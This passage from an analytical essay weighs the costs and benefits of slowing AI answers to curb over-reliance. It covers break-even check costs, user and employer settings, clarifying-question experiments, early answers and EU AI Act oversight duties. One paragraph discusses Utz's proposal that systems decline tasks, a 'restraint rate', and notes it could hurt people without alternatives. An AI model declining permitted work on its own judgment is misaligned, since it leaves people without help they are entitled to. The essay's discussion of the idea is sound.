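where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the mistake, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. The check could be a user opening a source, a second model reviewing a draft, or a reasoning mode that takes an extra minute.

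A check is worth its cost when a mistake would cost more than *c*/(*q* × *d*), where *c* is the cost of the check, *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, and *d* is the share of mistakes the check catches. If a $1 check catches 80% of mistakes and an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the break-even loss is $25. The check would save an average of $0.40 per answer if a mistake would cost $10, and $40 if a mistake would cost $1,000.

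Real checks often catch far fewer than 80% of mistakes. Even if opening a source caused the whole 12.8-point difference that Kim and colleagues found, *d* would be only 12.8%, and the break-even loss would rise from $25 to about $156. A more accurate model also raises the break-even loss. If only 0.5% of answers were wrong, even the check that catches 80% of mistakes would be worthwhile only for losses above $250.

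The rule leaves out right answers that people reject because of the check. Including them adds (1 − *q*) × *f* × *R* to the cost, where *f* is the chance that the check makes someone reject a right answer and *R* is the resulting loss. If *f* is 5% and *R* is $10, this adds about $0.48 to the $1 check and raises the break-even loss from $25 to about $37.

Few people could put a figure on the loss *L* for a question about a tenancy agreement or a lump in the neck. But they only need an exact figure when *L* is close to the break-even point, and for many questions it obviously isn't.

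### Why one setting is wrong for some questions

The table compares four policies for using the $1 check on 1,000 questions. A mistake costs $1,000 on a serious question and $10 on any other. The amounts are the average losses prevented, minus the cost of checking.

| Policy | If 100 questions are serious | If one question is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Check everything | $3,360 | −$560 |
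| Check only the serious questions | $3,900 | $39 |
| Check 80% of the serious questions and 10% of the others | $3,066 | −$29 |

Checking everything is much better than checking nothing in the first column and much worse in the second. In both columns, using a single setting for all questions means either wasting $0.60 on every minor question by checking everything or giving up $39 on every serious one by checking nothing.

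Choosing which questions to check works only if the product chooses well. In the first column, the imperfect selection in the last row does worse than checking everything, because missing a serious question costs much more than an unnecessary check. The product would have to find about 88% of the serious questions to do better than checking everything. In the second column, it finds most of the serious questions but loses money on about 100 unnecessary checks.

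### Careful on risky topics or doubtful answers

A product could use a slower default only for certain topics, searching the web, reasoning for longer or running a second review whenever someone asks about medicine, law or money. It would need to recognise the stakes from what the user typed. Models seem to have some ability to do this, since those that Reis and colleagues tested gave stronger advice to see a doctor when symptoms were more urgent. That study didn't test whether a more careful default for urgent questions would reduce over-reliance.

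A request's topic is also an imperfect guide to its risk. The man who developed bromide poisoning had asked for diet advice, and Aarons had asked for a summary of a transcript, neither of which sounds especially dangerous. A question about a lethal dose does sound dangerous, but it may be harmless research for a novel.

The difficulty of a question is a poor guide to how serious a wrong answer would be. Looking up the dose of a common medicine is easy, for example, but a mistake could be serious. Yet Android Authority describes ChatGPT's "Think" button as an option for "more mentally demanding queries", and the router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 also took difficulty into account. OpenAI comes a little closer to accounting for stakes in its advice on the thinking slider, where it suggests a higher setting for "decisions that need more thought" as well as for work such as coding.

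Utz (2026), in *Environmental Slow AI*, argues for pauses and confirmations where the cost or consequences of an action call for reflection. Utz is mainly concerned with the energy and water that AI uses, and doesn't test the argument with an experiment. Utz also suggests measuring a "restraint rate", which is how often a system declines a task or recommends a conventional tool when that tool would do as well. This measure would also suit over-reliance, and sending someone to a calculator for arithmetic takes them little effort. Utz expects people to disagree about tasks where AI helps only slightly, so it would be hard to decide when a system should hold back.

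A product could instead check an answer when the model's confidence in it is low. This requires estimating *q* for each answer, using a score that is reliably lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Gemini 4 Argon's results on hard factual questions suggest that some models can now distinguish many of the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. Checking only low-confidence answers would still miss any mistake the model makes consistently.

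The right trigger also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer could lose the user $10, the $1 check is justified only when the answer has more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong. If the possible loss is $1,000, that threshold falls to 0.125%. A company that used one confidence threshold for every question would have the same problem as before. The experiments on hedges and highlights provide only indirect evidence, because they tested whether people responded to doubt, and this kind of check could run without any action from the user.

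### Can users choose for themselves?

A product could make people choose between "faster" and "more careful" the first time they use it, with neither option preselected, so that nobody gets a setting just because they never opened a menu. But people would choose before knowing what they would ask, and the same setting would apply to everything unless they were prompted again. A forced choice also works only if people can judge whether a wait is worthwhile.

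*To Use or Not to Use* (Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) found that people often misjudge whether to use an AI tool. In the study, 508 people copied pictures by filling in a grid of 225 numbered cells with the right colours. They could do it by hand or use a simulated AI tool that filled in the grid after a delay of 0 to 210 seconds, with an error rate of 0% to 75%. If they used the tool, they had to correct its errors.

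Everyone tried both methods, knowing the tool's delay and error rate in advance. They then said how long they would wait for a tool with a given error rate, and how many errors they would tolerate with a given delay. The researchers compared these answers with each person's own times. The tool saves time when

waiting time + time spent fixing errors < time by hand.

One participant took 180 seconds to do the task by hand and 50 seconds to fix the tool's errors. Any wait under 130 seconds for the tool would therefore have saved time, but the participant was willing to wait only 45 seconds.

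People judged well whether to use the tool when it was very good or very bad. They tended to refuse it when it was fairly accurate but slow (5–15% of cells wrong, a wait of 25–100 seconds), which Qiao and colleagues call the "gulf of impatience". They tended to accept it when it was fast but inaccurate (50–75% of cells wrong, a wait of at most 25 seconds), which they call the "gulf of overreliance".

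Over-reliance here means using a tool that makes the job slower. Participants couldn't finish with a wrong cell, so the experiment doesn't show whether impatient people accept more wrong answers. The result is still discouraging for letting users choose a speed. Participants could see the delay and error rate, had just practised and had been told to finish as fast as they could. A chatbot user choosing between "Instant" and "High" has to guess how many errors the extra time will prevent.

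The experiment may overstate how much people lose by waiting in ordinary life, because a warning and an alert sound discouraged participants from leaving the page. Someone who can answer an email while a chatbot works loses less and might reasonably wait longer.

### Can employers choose?

Employers are in some ways better placed to apply the rule. They know what their staff do, they bear many of the losses, and they could set a careful default for payroll and a fast one for brainstorming slogans. To do so, they need controls that match the risk that worries them.

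ChatGPT gives administrators only partial control over its defaults. OpenAI leaves "dots", its agents that keep working between conversations, off by default for Enterprise customers. But Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026) found no separate administrator switch for Intelligent UI, the October 2026 feature that puts charts, calculators and other interactive tools into answers. It warns that these tools "look finished and official", and advises staff to check the sums before using them in a budget or board memo. Enterprise administrators can turn off access to GPT-6 Sol, the model behind the feature, but that is a drastic step if they only want to disable the interactive tools. They also can't control how staff use free personal accounts.

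A locked setting would stop people from switching a check off, as many Claude Code users did with its permission prompts, but it wouldn't make them pay attention to the check. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when shown the prompt.

### Clarifying questions

Asking the user a question before answering is a slower default that people tend to like, but it can also make them less careful. *Is That Clear?* reports a November 2026 experiment in which 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, finding a flat or planning a group dinner. Each decision had three fixed requirements. The assistant first asked half the people two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. It answered the rest straight away and picked the preferences at random.

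The researchers assembled the answers from paragraphs that AI models had written in advance. Two of the three answers each person saw broke a stated requirement. In one case, someone needed a smart lock installed within a week and said they would rather install it themselves. The answer gave them a plan for installing it themselves, but the lock took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
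|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Asked for a change because of a preference | 19% | 11% |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People got answers that suited them better, asked for fewer changes and spent about 46 seconds less on each answer, not counting the time they took to answer the questions. They also accepted correct answers more often, partly because those answers suited them better. Someone who rejected a correct plan because it ignored their taste wasn't making a mistake, so the 61% acceptance rate doesn't imply an under-reliance rate of 39%.

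The drawback was that people accepted a third more of the wrong answers. Most of the increase came from mistakes in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of wrong answers when the mistake was in one of those parts and 43% when it was elsewhere. After choosing who would install the lock, they may have felt that installation was dealt with. They may also have skimmed a paragraph that plainly reflected their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

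Ratings of trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a company that tracked only trust and satisfaction would have seen nothing to worry about. Most participants also considered themselves careful. Of the 180, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI.

At these acceptance rates, clarifying questions would reduce the total number of wrong answers people accept only if they cut the share of answers that are wrong by more than a quarter (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75). They might well do that when the main risk is that the assistant misunderstands the request, but they are less likely to help with factual errors, which people also find harder to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error.

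The researchers suggest that an assistant could run extra checks on the parts of its answer that it had asked the user about, since users read those parts less carefully. This selective default has an unusually clear trigger, because the assistant has a record of its own questions. The researchers haven't tested it. Also, no real flat or car depended on the outcome for their participants, who might have read more carefully if one had.

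### Answering before the checking is finished

Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering before it finishes working and then, as OpenAI puts it, "add more findings without another prompt". This shortens the wait, but a user who gets what they came for from the opening and leaves will miss anything the model adds later.

Whether to answer before the same $1 check finishes depends on how much a mistake would cost. This example assumes that the check's whole cost is waiting, that an early answer removes the wait, and that 30% of people act on the early answer and never see a correction. If a mistake would cost $10, the check loses $0.60 on average when people wait for it, but gains $0.28 when they get an early answer. If a mistake would cost $1,000, the check gains $39 with waiting and only $28 with an early answer. The two approaches are equal when a mistake would cost about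 $83, so answering early is better for casual questions and waiting is better for serious ones.

This calculation favors early answers because it assumes that the model corrects itself clearly and that everyone still reading accepts the correction. OpenAI's release notes describe additions to an answer, but they don't explain what happens when a later finding contradicts the opening. The model could rewrite the first lines, put a correction underneath or leave the two versions side by side. The notes also don't give figures for how often such contradictions occur or how many users notice them. Research on anchoring gives some reason to worry that users will hold on to the first answer, though the experiments didn't involve an AI that changed its own answer.

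Speech makes a correction harder still, because a voice assistant can't revise a sentence that the user has already heard. Willison, in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, quotes OpenAI's description of a ChatGPT voice model that hands harder questions to a stronger model and "can keep talking with you" in the meantime. It's harmless for the voice model to make small talk or say that it is looking something up, but riskier for it to offer a provisional answer. In October OpenAI gave the model more short phrases for telling people that it is searching, which should at least make clear that more is coming. A written answer could carry a similar notice until the model has finished.

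### Who gains and who pays?

A company doesn't face the same *L* as its users. If an uncaught mistake costs a user $1,000 and the company bears only 1% of that through lost customers, refunds or lawsuits, then a check that prevents $40 of harm on average is worth $0.40 to the company. The company also pays for the extra computing and may lose customers who dislike waiting. It could sensibly leave the check off even though its users, taken together, would be better off with it on.

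AI companies face commercial pressure to provide fast answers. Slow answers reportedly reduced ChatGPT's daily use before OpenAI withdrew automatic reasoning from free accounts. In September 2026, OpenAI launched a $500-a-month plan that includes "Ultrafast", a quicker version of its GPT-6 Astra model for work and coding tasks. Customers who pay for that presumably know what their time is worth. But if most people are as impatient as Qiao and colleagues' participants, a company could lose users by adding a wait, even one that would have saved them time overall.

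User ratings often create the same incentive. People tend to find effective friction annoying, and they liked the clarifying questions that made them accept more mistakes. Accuracy also sells, and companies advertise lower error rates. But they have more reason to invest in a better model or an invisible check, which requires no effort from users, than in a pause that users resent.

Some people who bear the losses never used the product. Aarons paid the fine, but his client's appeal depended on the brief. A patient who receives a faulty AI-drafted reply cannot change the product's settings and may not know they exist. These losses are part of *L*, but neither the company nor the user has to count them when choosing between a fast answer and a careful one.

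Utz argues that the people who design a system should bear the burden. If it were left to individuals, it would fall to users with the means to deliberate, and the infrastructure would stay the same. Utz is writing about environmental harm, but the argument applies fairly well to errors too. Utz also warns that restraint could most hurt people who have no alternative to AI. For example, a chatbot that declines medical questions is a much bigger problem for someone without a doctor than for someone who has one.

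### What does EU law require?

Regulation could make companies count some of these losses. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias, and be able to disregard, override or reverse the output or stop the system.

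The duty covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and helping judges research facts and law, as well as AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone asks it about their symptoms, but a company that adapts one to rank job applicants may take on the duties of a high-risk provider.

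These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Article 14 doesn't prescribe a default. A provider could add a delay, a second review, a confidence score or a paragraph in the training manual, as long as the result makes effective oversight possible. Some providers may choose the manual because the article mentions awareness of automation bias, but awareness is unlikely to be enough for a recruiter who has a minute per application, since the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment relied more on the AI's estimates when they were short of time.
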